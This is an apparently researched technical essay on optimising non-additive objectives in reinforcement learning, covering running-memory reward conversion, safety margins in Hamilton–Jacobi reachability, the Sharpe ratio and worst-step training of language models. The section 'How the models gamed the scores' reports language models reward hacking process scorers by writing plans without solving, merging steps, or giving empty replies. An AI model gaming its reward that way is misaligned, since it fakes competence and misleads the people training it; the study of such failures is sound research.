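Tang and colleagues find the best policy by working backwards from the end, choosing the action in each state that gives the best value of $r \triangleright \tau$. This method works only if a continuation that is better than another remains at least as good when the same scores come before both. The sum, minimum and maximum have this property, but the mean does not.

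Suppose a worker wants the highest mean score over a whole run, and her first task scores 0. She can then do either one task that scores 1 or ten tasks that score 0.9 each. The ten tasks are the better choice because they give a mean of 9/11, or about 0.82, over the whole run, while the single task gives 0.5. Choosing backwards picks the single task because it compares only the means of the remaining tasks, 1 and 0.9.

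This is consistent with the optimality theorem that Tang and colleagues prove, because they define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as every other from every state, and the worker has no such policy. But the worker's case shows that writing an operator as a fold isn't enough to optimise it, even in a deterministic environment. Variance has the same problem.

### Running memory

The worker could choose correctly if she took her first score into account. Nägele and colleagues make this into a general method. They add a running memory $h$, a summary of the past scores, to the state. They then replace each step score with a payment equal to the change in the objective:

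$$\text{payment}_t = f(r_0, \dots, r_t) - f(r_0, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

These changes add up to the value of the whole run, as in the argument by Bowling and colleagues. Nägele and colleagues give an ordinary learning algorithm a memory from which it can calculate each reward.

For the minimum, $h$ is the lowest score so far and the first payment is the first score. A new score $r$ changes the minimum from $h$ to $\min(h, r)$, so the payment is

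$$\min(h, r) - h = \min(0,\ r - h).$$

The agent loses something only when it sets a new low. For the maximum, $h$ is the highest score so far, and the same steps give a payment of $\max(0, r - h)$. For the product, $h$ starts at 1 and becomes $hr$, so the payment is $hr - h = h(r-1)$. These are the payments for a courier run with scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Objective | Delivery 1 | Delivery 2 | Delivery 3 | Delivery 4 | Total |
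|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | −0.4 | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.024 | −0.784 |

The product of the four scores is 0.216. The rewards add up to −0.784, which is 1 less, because the running product held in memory starts at 1. Subtracting the same constant from every run's total doesn't change how the runs rank.

Nägele and colleagues prove that, for every policy, the expected total of the payments equals the expected value of $f$, including in random environments. Any method that finds the best policy for the payments therefore finds the best policy for $f$. Existing convergence proofs for standard algorithms also apply.

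The total is correct only if the agent doesn't discount the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, run C gets a reward of 0.9 at the first delivery and −0.5 at the fourth, so its discounted total is 0.9 − 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.54. A run that scores 0.5 every time has a total of 0.5. The agent would prefer run C, although its minimum is only 0.4, because the drop comes late. Dividing each reward by $\gamma^t$ corrects this, but the state must then include the step number. Many standard learning programs discount by default, so anyone using one with this conversion needs to check its discount setting.

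### How large the memory gets

Storing the whole list of past scores always works, but the list grows with every step. Nägele and colleagues show that storing a fixed number of values is enough if $f$ depends only on the step count and a fixed set of running results, each updated by an operation such as addition, multiplication, minimum or maximum. All the operators in the first table meet this condition.

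Remembering even one figure can greatly increase the number of states. If the courier's scores come in tenths from 0 to 1, the lowest score so far has 11 possible values, so an environment with 100 states grows to about 1,100. For the mean over 100 deliveries, the memory holds the number of deliveries and a total with up to 1,001 possible values. A learning agent that uses a neural network doesn't list every combination, but it still has to learn how its best action varies with the memory. CVaR also needs a running memory, even when the operator within each run is an ordinary sum.

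A two-step example from Nägele and colleagues shows why memory matters for the minimum when scores are random. At the first step, the agent has no choice and scores 1 or −1 with equal probability. At the second, it can take a safe action that scores 0 or a risky action that scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The objective is the expected minimum of the two scores.

| First score | Expected minimum, safe action | Expected minimum, risky action |
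|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **0.7** |
| −1 | **−1** | −1.1 |

After a first score of 1, the safe action is sure to lower the minimum to 0, so the risk is worth taking. After a −1, nothing can raise the minimum and the risky action might lower it, so the safe action is better. An agent that remembers its first score gets an average minimum of (0.7 − 1)/2 = −0.15. An agent without memory has to act the same way in both cases, so it averages −0.2 if it always takes the risk and −0.5 if it never does.

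Nägele and colleagues report that an earlier method, which Cui and Yu published in 2023, takes the safe action and averages −0.5. Most of the gap appears to come from the initial value, though they attribute the failure to the missing memory. The reported action values, 0 for the safe action and −0.2 for the risky one, are what the calculation gives if it starts from 0 at the end of the run. If it starts from +∞, as the fold for a minimum requires, the values are 0 and 0.7, so the agent would always take the risk and average −0.2. Memory accounts for the remaining 0.05 of the gap.

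### Why averaging has to wait

Methods without memory often average over random outcomes before combining the scores, as Quah and Quek's 2006 method for the maximum did. If an agent scores 5 now and then either 0 or 10 with equal probability, its expected maximum is 7.5, but averaging the second score first gives a maximum of 5.

This error can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent could take a guaranteed 6 instead of the gamble, which would make its maximum 6. The gamble is better because its expected maximum is 7.5, but an agent that averages before taking the maximum would value the gamble at 5 and choose the 6.

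The error is more worrying for the minimum, because it hides risk. Suppose the alternative to the gamble is now a certain 4. After a 5, the gamble gives a minimum of 0 or 5, which averages to 2.5, so the agent should take the 4. An agent that averages first treats the gamble as a certain 5 and chooses it, accepting an even chance of scoring 0. In general, any error from averaging first understates an expected maximum and overstates an expected minimum.

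The two orders agree when nothing is random, which is why several methods have guarantees only for deterministic environments. According to Nägele and colleagues, these include Quah and Quek's method and Cui and Yu's extension of it to a wider class of operators. Veviurko and colleagues removed the restriction for the maximum in 2024 by adding memory to the state.

Even in deterministic environments, the memory did no harm in a small test. Nägele and colleagues compared their method with Cui and Yu's on 30 random grids, ten each of sizes three, four and five, where the objective was the lowest score along the path. They trained five agents per grid with each method, and their own method reached better final results on average and learned about as fast.

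Tang and colleagues handle chance by keeping a probability distribution of results for each state instead of a single result. They apply the update rule to every possible result and average at the end. In the example with 0 or 10, including the earlier 5 changes the possible results to 5 and 10, which average to 7.5. This method evaluates a fixed policy correctly.

Finding the best policy this way remains an open problem. Tang and colleagues cite Bellemare and colleagues, who showed that, even for the discounted sum, the optimality equation brings guesses closer together only in their averages, not in their whole distributions. Tang and colleagues leave convergence in random environments, and risk measures such as CVaR, to future work. A distribution of future results also contains no information about past scores. In the two-step example, a policy that depends only on the current state can't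 do better than −0.2, however accurately the agent predicts what comes next.

### Which objectives are tractable in general

When the memory has to hold the whole history, the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Wang, Zhong and colleagues, in *Planning with General Objective Functions* (2020), look for conditions that prevent this. They consider deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions, runs of $H$ steps, and scores and objectives between 0 and 1. Their algorithm can calculate the objective $f$ for any list of scores but knows nothing else about it, apart from three conditions:

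- **Symmetry:** reordering the scores doesn't change $f$.
- **Approximate homogeneity:** raising each score by a factor of at most $1 + \bar\delta$ changes $f$ by no more than a small tolerance.
- **Insensitivity to small entries:** replacing every score below $\hat\delta$ with 0 also changes $f$ by no more than a small tolerance.

The algorithm rounds every score to one of the levels $\hat\delta$, $\hat\delta(1+\bar\delta)$, $\hat\delta(1+\bar\delta)^2$ and so on, or to 0 if it is below $\hat\delta$. Thanks to symmetry, it only has to know how many steps landed on each level. Working backwards, it lists every set of counts that can follow from each state, then evaluates $f$ on all the sets available from the start. If one evaluation of $f$ takes time $T$, the running time is

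$$O\Big((|S||A| + T)\cdot H^{\Theta(\log(1/\hat\delta)/\bar\delta)}\Big),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For fixed tolerances this is polynomial in $H$, but the exponent can be large. With $\hat\delta$ and $\bar\delta$ both at 0.1 there are 25 levels above zero, and $H^{25}$ for a run of 100 steps is $10^{50}$. The theorem separates tractable objectives from intractable ones in principle and doesn't promise a practical algorithm for all of them.

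Some objectives have much faster methods. To maximise the $k$-th largest score, Wang and colleagues round scores to multiples of $\varepsilon$. For each multiple, ordinary dynamic programming finds the largest number of steps that can score at least that much. The answer is the highest multiple for which this number is at least $k$. The running time is proportional to $|S||A|H/\varepsilon$. Setting $k = 1$ gives the maximum, $k = H$ gives the minimum, and a value near $H/2$ gives the median, which has no exact fold of fixed size.

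Wang and colleagues also prove that if any of the three conditions is dropped, some objectives can't be optimized efficiently. Their examples work like a combination lock. At each of $H$ steps, the agent picks one of two actions, and both lead to the same next state. In the example without symmetry, the actions score 1/2 and 1. The objective is 1 if the sequence of scores matches a secret sequence and 1/2 if it doesn't. A nearly correct sequence scores the same as any other wrong one, so the algorithm has to try exponentially many of the $2^H$ possible sequences. For 30 steps, there are over a billion possible sequences.

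The other two examples give every action a different score, so even an unordered list of scores is enough to identify the agent's action at each step. Without approximate homogeneity, the two scores at a step can differ by as little as $1/(4H)$ and still matter. Without insensitivity to small entries, the secret can be encoded in scores extremely close to 0.

These results concern algorithms that must handle a whole family of objectives by trying out lists of scores. They don't show that every objective that doesn't meet all three conditions is hard to optimise. For example, the discounted sum isn't symmetric, but it can be optimised efficiently using the Bellman equation.

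A long product is another exception. It is symmetric and insensitive to small entries, but it fails approximate homogeneity at any fixed tolerance. If each of 100 steps scores 0.99, the product is 0.37, but raising every score by 1 per cent, to 0.9999, raises the product to 0.99. Keeping such changes small requires shrinking $\bar\delta$ roughly in proportion to $1/H$, which puts $H$ into the exponent of the running time.

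The product of positive scores is easy to maximise in a deterministic system. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger product has a larger logarithm, so the agent can replace each score $r$ with $\log r$ and maximise an ordinary sum. An algorithm that can only evaluate $f$ cannot find this transformation.

Wang and colleagues leave random environments as an open question. The conversion by Nägele and colleagues covers them, but it gives no general bound on the size of the memory.

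### Landing a spacecraft

Nägele and colleagues tested their conversion on a simulated lunar lander in a random wind. The agent earns points for a safe landing and loses a few for using its engines. They added a penalty on the highest speed during the run, as an engineer might do to limit frictional heating:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t - c \max_t v_t\Big],$$

where $v_t$ is the speed at step $t$ and $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. The memory holds the highest speed so far, and the agent pays only when it exceeds that speed. The comparison agents had an additive objective instead, with a penalty of $c v_t^2$ at every step. For each of several values of $c$, the experiment used five agents of each kind.

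At a given top speed, the agents penalised for top speed consistently earned more of the original points. This is partly to be expected, because they trained on the quantity the comparison measured, while the others trained on a substitute. The substitute also penalises a lander for moving moderately fast for a long time, which doesn't raise its top speed. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can learn the intended objective directly, in a random environment and with a standard algorithm.

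The lander experiment by Tang and colleagues changed only the operator and kept the original step scores. They trained agents with five operators, using four random seeds for each:

| Operator | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum | A balanced, smooth descent with little fuel |
| Discounted maximum | Aggressive thrust, erratic flight and a greater risk of hard landings |
| Minimum | A cautious descent without sudden changes of thrust |
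| Discounted sum plus discounted maximum | Much like the discounted sum, but slightly more aggressive |
| Discounted sum minus variance | Hovering until the mission ended |

The last agent hovered because any landing, safe or not, makes the scores vary. Hovering keeps the scores steady, so the algorithm doesn't appear to have failed.

Tang and colleagues describe these flight patterns mostly in words and sample trajectories. They ran four seeds per operator, so the hovering and erratic flights are better evidence than the slight difference between the discounted sum and the version that adds the maximum. They saw a similar contrast in a task where an agent steered through wind towards a goal. The maximum favoured high-scoring routes, and the minimum gave more conservative and consistent paths.

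### Searching for the best state

In some search tasks, only the best state found counts. An agent that simplifies a diagram can keep the simplest version it found, even if its later changes made the diagram more complicated. Nägele and colleagues score each step by the reduction in cost, so the objective is the highest running total of the scores. The memory holds the gap between the current cost and the lowest cost so far. If the cost goes from 10 to 12 and then to 8, the agent's reward is 0 for the first step and 2 for the second.

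An ordinary sum would subtract 2 for the first step and add 4 for the second. Both objectives give a total of 2 here, but only the ordinary sum penalises a detour that leads nowhere, so the best-state objective gives agents more freedom to explore.

In tests on diagrams that represent quantum processes, with 20 changes per run, agents trained on the ordinary sum needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance as agents trained on the best-state objective. Results were mixed in the design of quantum programs. On five tasks that involved preparing a quantum state, average performance over the course of training was 3 to 62 per cent higher with the best-state objective. On five tasks that involved finding error-correcting codes, the difference was at most about 0.2 per cent.

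The method also learned slowly at first when runs lasted many hundreds of steps. Nägele and colleagues suggest this is because the agent mostly raises the cost early in training, so nearly all its rewards are 0 and it has little to learn from.

### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment performance, divides the mean of a series of returns by their standard deviation. Many versions first subtract the return on a risk-free investment. An investor can raise the ratio by earning higher or steadier returns.

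Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give two reasons why ordinary dynamic programming can't maximise the Sharpe ratio. The objective is a ratio, and it contains a variance, which measures each return against an average that depends on the whole policy. They replace the ratio with a series of easier problems. A policy's ratio is above some number $\beta$ exactly when its mean minus $\beta$ times its standard deviation is positive, so an algorithm can start with a guess for $\beta$, look for a policy with a higher ratio, and use that policy's ratio as the next guess. Ma and colleagues apply this idea to the squared mean and the variance, and prove that the ratio rises from round to round and converges to the best possible value.

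In their ratio, Ma and colleagues measure every score against the policy's overall average, whereas Nägele and colleagues optimise a ratio calculated within each run and then averaged over runs. The two differ for the earlier example of a policy that scores 0.9 at every step in half its runs and 0.1 at every step in the other half. Across all runs, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the ratio is 1.25. Within each run, the standard deviation is 0 and the ratio is infinite. An investor who worries about ending up in the bad half should prefer the overall version.

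Nägele and colleagues trained agents to divide money each day among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. One group maximised the exact Sharpe ratio within the run, tracking the mean return, the mean squared return and the number of steps. The other used the differential Sharpe ratio, an older approximation that gives the agent an ordinary score at each step. In each of ten overlapping periods, the researchers trained agents on five years of data, selected the best agent on the sixth year and tested it on the seventh.

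| Average Sharpe ratio | Exact ratio | Differential approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | **13.33 ± 1.14** | 10.51 ± 1.65 |
| Evaluation years | 1.35 ± 0.15 | **1.43 ± 0.18** |
| Test years | 0.51 ± 0.09 | **0.53 ± 0.26** |

The exact objective gave a clear advantage in training, but the advantage disappeared on new data. Nägele and colleagues conclude that the agents had overfitted, meaning that they had learned patterns peculiar to the training years. Ratios above 10 in training and about 0.5 in testing support this. The optimiser succeeded in raising the ratio on past prices, but that ratio was a poor guide to performance on later prices.

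Tang and colleagues ran a test in the same market environment, using the fold for the mean and variance. Their method reached a test ratio of 1.12 ± 0.92, against 0.48 ± 0.79 for the method of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 ± 1.22 for the approximation. These are means and standard deviations over five random seeds. The lead over Nägele and colleagues is 0.64, with a standard error of about 0.54, so chance could easily explain it.

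## The minimum over time

A run's lowest step score meets a standard exactly when every step's score does, so the minimum is the natural operator for "never fall below a standard". With binary scores, it can also express "never do X". Suppose X is selling a drug without having seen a prescription, and each of a pharmacist's sales scores 0 if she does X and 1 if she doesn't. The minimum is 1 if she never does X during the run and 0 otherwise, so its average over runs is the probability that she never does X. This is also the probability that a run satisfies the formula □¬X.

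With graded scores, the average minimum and the probability of meeting the standard can rank policies differently, as they did for X and Y. A designer who cares only about the standard should first convert each score to 1 if it meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't. A near miss then counts the same as a disaster, which gives a learning agent less information to learn from.

### Safety margins

Control engineers use the minimum to work out whether a vehicle or robot can stay out of danger. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for verifying and designing safe controllers, each state $s$ has a margin $h(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A negative margin means failure. The safety value of a state is the highest worst margin that any policy can secure from there. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the definition and the matching Bellman equation, which in simplified notation are

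$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad V(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

Suppose a car must stop before the line at a level crossing. At each step the driver can cut her speed by 1 metre per step, and the car then moves at the new speed. At 6 metres from the line and a speed of 3, hard braking takes the car to 4 metres and then 3, where it stops, so the safety value is 3. At 2 metres and the same speed, hard braking takes the car to the line and then a metre past it. The margin at 2 metres is still 2, but the safety value is −1, because the driver can no longer avoid failure.

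*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) adds an opponent that tries to cause failure and can respond instantly to the controller. The opponent might represent wind or a pursuing aircraft. A positive value then means that the controller can stay safe whatever the opponent does, so the method doesn't require estimating probabilities.

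For random environments, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) averages over the possible next states before taking the minimum. Averaging first hides risk, as in the earlier gamble between 0 and 10. Suppose the margin is 5 now and will either stay at 5 forever, with probability 0.9, or fall to −1. With almost no discounting, the state's value is about 4.4, despite the one-in-ten chance of failure. With this equation, a positive value guarantees safety only if the opponent controls everything uncertain.

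The safety value contains no information about the task, so even a parked car may have the best safety margin. Engineers therefore often use it to filter the actions of a separate task policy, replacing any action that would make failure unavoidable. According to Rao and colleagues, such filters cause jerky motion when the task policy keeps moving the system towards the safety boundary. Their method caps the value of future task rewards at the safety value and had almost no safety violations in simulated tests.

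### Discounting a minimum

Without discounting, the safety equation can have many solutions, like the earlier equation for the machine that always scores 0.7. Akametalu and colleagues point out that any constant below every possible margin solves the safety equation. An algorithm that starts from the margins finds the right solution, but one that starts from an arbitrary guess may not.

The discounted minimum removes this ambiguity. But discounting is supposed to make later steps matter less, and a positive margin becomes more likely to be the minimum as it shrinks towards 0. A negative margin shrinks towards 0 from below, so a late failure looks mild. Akametalu and colleagues conclude that this kind of discounting works only if no score is positive. They subtract the highest possible margin $L$ from every margin, discount, take the minimum and add $L$ back:

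$$L + \min_t \gamma^t\,\big(h(s_t) - L\big).$$

Fisac and colleagues proposed another repair in 2019, which later work on learned safety values uses widely:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ acts as the probability that the run continues. If the run stops, the current margin counts; if it continues, the lower of that margin and the next state's value does. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the idea to humanoid robots, explains that this equation has exactly one solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the machine, the equation gives 0.7 from any starting guess, whereas the discounted minimum gives 0.

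Both repairs can still miss a late failure. The table compares three runs of eleven steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 1$.

| Margins | Plain minimum | Discounted minimum | Akametalu and colleagues | Fisac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, then 0.9 ten times | 0.6 | 0.314 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5, except −0.5 at the second step | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.4 |
| 0.5, except −0.5 at the last step | −0.5 | −0.174 | 0.477 | 0.151 |

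In the first run, the discounted minimum comes from the last step, although that step was one of the best. Both repairs correct this. But in the third run, which ends in failure, both repairs give a positive value, while the discounted minimum is correctly negative.

With these margins, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lets Fisac and colleagues' equation give a negative value to a failure up to 68 steps away, instead of 6. But reducing the error in a starting guess to one per cent of its initial size then takes up to 459 sweeps, instead of 44.

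Engineers still use discounted versions because learning algorithms need an equation with one solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted version. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted versions gain convergence by changing what the value means. It proposes an operator that leaves the boundary of the reachable set unchanged, and reports close agreement with conventional solutions in numerical tests.

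Learning the safety values adds further errors. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that estimating these values well takes many samples and that neural networks can forget what they learned earlier. Both problems make it hard to guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

### Training language models on their worst step

A language model can solve a mathematics problem in a series of written steps. A process reward model, here called a scorer, is a second model that rates each step. Researchers had already used such scorers to choose among finished answers, often by picking the answer whose lowest step score was highest. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used the same rule for training. Their method, PURE, maximises

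$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big],$$

where $r_i$ is the score of step $i$.

Training algorithms also need to know how much credit each step deserves. PURE gives the minimum to every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 to every later step, since later steps don't change the minimum. A softmax weighting achieves this without changes to the rest of the training code:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i .$$

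The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. As it approaches 0, the worst step keeps its whole score and every other step gets 0. Adding the transformed scores from any step onward then gives the credit for that step. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, and the paper's temperature of 0.1, the result is almost exactly the minimum:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
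|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Credit under the sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Transformed score | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Credit under the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Before any comparison with other answers, the sum gives positive credit even to the flawed third step, because a good step follows it. The minimum discourages that step, but it also discourages the two sound steps before it. Similarly, in ordinary training, a wrong final answer counts against every step.

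Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. They then trained three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 problems of medium to high difficulty from the MATH dataset. One version of the training used only the step scores, another used only a check of the final answer, and a third used step scores for every problem and checked the final answer for a tenth of them. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five mathematics benchmarks.

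| Base model | Before training | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Step scores and some checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | **47.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | **53.3** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | **43.3** |

These results are for the best saved version of each model. Training with step scores also took about 30 per cent as many training steps as training with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. But most of the lead of 53.3 over 49.3 comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the scores were 82.5 and 60.0. The averages on the other four are 46.0 and 45.4. The corresponding lead for Qwen2.5-7B doesn't depend on AMC23.

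When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores instead of taking the minimum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without answer checks. By step 80 the benchmark average had fallen to around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

A sum can grow with the number of steps, while a minimum always stays within the range of a single score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training collapsed because good steps made up for bad ones or because long answers produced very large totals.

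### How the models gamed the scores

The minimum delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. At step 270 of training on step scores alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the approximate minimum score rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments without answer checks. Across their experiments they describe three kinds of gaming:

- **Thinking without solving.** Under the sum, a model learned to write plans, which the scorer rated highly, and avoid calculations, which could be wrong. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it listed seven stages of a solution and carried out none of them.
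- **One long step.** The scorer treated a blank line as the end of a step. With one way of comparing answers, those with more steps lost more points, so a model stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it gave the length of a triangle's median as √545, in a single step. The correct length is 30.
- **No steps.** A model replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The scorer rated each step without knowing whether anything would follow, and it gave these replies high scores.

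The first kind comes from the sum, and the second from a choice in the training algorithm that Cheng and colleagues later changed. The third was the most common when the minimum was the only objective. Adding a step can never raise a minimum, so a model that gets a good score for an empty reply cannot raise that score by attempting the problem.

Cheng and colleagues recommend checking a tenth of the final answers to prevent this. That worked in their tests, but doubling the weight of the step scores led to a different failure. At step 361, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive answers that happened to be correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

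A later experiment casts doubt on the recommendation. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran PURE's code on the same three base models, using three random seeds for each, but with a different scorer trained on the same human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to game the scores within 50 steps, rather than 270 as in the original experiment. Models trained on this scorer eventually wrote empty or very short replies, even when the researchers checked a tenth of the answers. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gaming began earlier with the checks than without them.

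Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the original learning rate when training on step scores alone, which may explain part of the faster collapse. The learning rate can't explain why the answer checks failed, because the original experiments with checks used the same rate.

The second scorer, trained without human labels, did much better. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training with no sign of gaming, and the larger one solved 82.9 per cent of problems on one benchmark, against 80.1 per cent after training on answer checks alone. However, Qwen2.5-7B began to game this scorer after about 100 steps. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly split the equation into two cases and stopped, and the scorer gave this answer 0.99. All these runs used the same operator, so the scorer accounts for much of the difference in when and how models gamed it.

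Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) test the minimum more cleanly in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions and compared the minimum step score with the mean, which, unlike a sum, doesn't grow with the number of steps. Everything else stayed the same. Accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points above the untrained model under the minimum, but ended up 0.9 points below it under the mean. Meanwhile, the mean step score approached its ceiling of 1 and the minimum levelled off around 0.74.

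With a mean, a model can offset a bad step by adding easy ones. Steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.67. Adding seven easy steps that score 0.95 raises the mean to 0.87 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. The comparison covers only one dataset, but it supports the claim that the minimum blocks this exploit.

### Nothing left to lose

After one bad step, a worst-step objective gives the agent no reason to do better than that step for the rest of the run. The running-memory rewards from the conversion by Nägele and colleagues, which start with the first score and then change only when the run sets a new low, make this visible. Suppose a courier robot's first delivery scores 0.3:

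| | Delivery 1 | Delivery 2 | Delivery 3 | Delivery 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of a careful robot | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Rewards of a careful robot | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Scores of a careless robot | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Rewards of a careless robot | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both robots get the same rewards, so even a tiny saving of fuel or time makes carelessness the better choice. If the first delivery scores 0 and scores can't be negative, nothing the robot does afterwards can change the minimum. With binary scores, this happens after any violation, so a pharmacist who has sold one drug without a prescription scores no worse for selling a hundred more.

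The leximin rule removes the effect. It sorts each run's scores from lowest to highest and compares the lowest scores first. If they tie, it compares the second lowest, and so on. The careful robot wins at the second comparison, 0.9 against 0.3. A robot that has made one bad delivery still has a reason to do well on all the others.

If scores come in tenths and every run has the same length, an ordinary undiscounted sum can produce the leximin ranking. For four deliveries, a score of 1 can carry no penalty, 0.9 a penalty of 1, 0.8 a penalty of 5, 0.7 a penalty of 25, and so on, multiplying by five at each level. Four steps at one level then carry a smaller total penalty than a single step at the level below. The agent needs no running memory, but the penalty for a score of 0 is 1,953,125. For runs of 100 steps, penalties that grow by a factor of 101 reach about $10^{18}$. A neural network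 would have difficulty learning from rewards on such different scales, because the largest penalties would make the rest negligible.

Leximin also needs a further rule for comparing runs of different lengths, and it doesn't determine how to average over runs that differ by chance. The penalties above do determine how to average, but only because the designer chose particular numbers. Other numbers that rank single runs identically could rank gambles differently.

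Averaging the worst $k$ steps is simpler. With $k = 2$, the careful robot gets 0.6 and the careless one 0.3, and the agent only has to remember its two lowest scores. But after two scores of 0.3, the robot again has nothing to gain from good deliveries. The average also does not enforce a strict floor, because scores of 0.1 and 0.9 count the same as two scores of 0.5. Even with binary scores, its expected value is no longer the probability of never breaking a rule.

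### No reason to exceed the floor

An agent that expects a low score can lose its reason to do well even before that score occurs. Suppose the robot's third delivery is up a mountain track and can't score more than 0.5. If the robot knows this at the start, it has no reason to score above 0.5 on the first two deliveries either, because scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same minimum as four scores of 0.5. Leximin breaks this tie as well.

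The opposite problem is that an agent maximising the minimum would accept any sacrifice in other steps for a small improvement in the worst one. If the robot could raise the mountain delivery to 0.51 by letting the other three fall from 0.9 to 0.51, the minimum would rise, although the sum would drop from 3.2 to 2.04. Leximin would also rank the change as an improvement.

A soft minimum limits such sacrifices by giving some weight to every score. The usual version is

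$$-T \log \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} e^{-r_i/T} \Big).$$

For single runs of equal length, the soft minimum with temperature $T$ gives the same ranking as adding up a penalty of $e^{-r/T}$ for each step. The penalty rises steeply as the score falls, but less steeply than leximin requires. With $T = 0.1$, a score of 0.3 carries about the same penalty as 7.4 scores of 0.5. An eight-step run with one 0.3 and seven perfect scores therefore beats a run of eight 0.5s, even though its worst score is lower. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to the worst step but leaves less reason to improve the others.

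PURE's weighted average is also a soft minimum, but unlike the logarithmic version, it can fall when a score rises. At $T = 0.1$, a run with scores of 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.324, while one with 0.3 and 0.9 gets only 0.301, because the higher second score has almost no weight. In general, raising a score lowers the average if that score is already more than $T$ above the average. Optimising this average exactly would therefore slightly favour mediocre scores over high ones on the better steps.

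Cheng and colleagues tested three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B, with checks on a tenth of the answers. The benchmark averages were 42.8 at 0.01, 45.6 at 0.1 and 42.8 at 1. However, the five benchmark scores for 0.1 are identical to those in the paper's main results for training without answer checks. One of the two sets may be mislabelled, so the advantage of 0.1 is uncertain.

A designer can also add a fraction of the sum to the minimum. With a weight of 0.1 on the sum, the careful robot in the earlier table gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the careless one gets 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.42, so every delivery affects the score. The lunar lander in the experiment by Nägele and colleagues had a mixed objective of this kind, points minus a penalty for top speed.

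When the objective mixes the minimum with the sum, gains on other steps can make up for a lower minimum, and the gain needed per step shrinks as runs get longer. Suppose the objective is the minimum plus 0.1 times the sum. In a run of 100 steps, an extra 0.06 on each of 99 steps adds 0.594, which outweighs the 0.55 lost when the remaining step falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Replacing the sum with the mean stops run length from affecting this trade-off, but then raising a step other than the lowest from 0.3 to 0.9 adds only 0.0006 to the objective. Using the mean also brings back the reward for adding easy steps that Fan and colleagues observed.

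### When doing nothing scores best

Every action carries some risk of a low score, so the minimum can favour doing nothing. If waiting scores 0.5, a robot that never leaves the depot beats one that makes a thousand excellent deliveries and one delivery that scores 0.45. Empty answers can win in the same way. The human-labelled scorer of Gadetsky and colleagues gave them about 0.65, so they beat any full solution with a step scored below that. None of the repairs above reliably solves this problem. Leximin compares the worst steps first, so it still ranks the empty answer above such a solution. Mixing the minimum with the sum helps only if the work adds enough to the sum to outweigh its worst moment.

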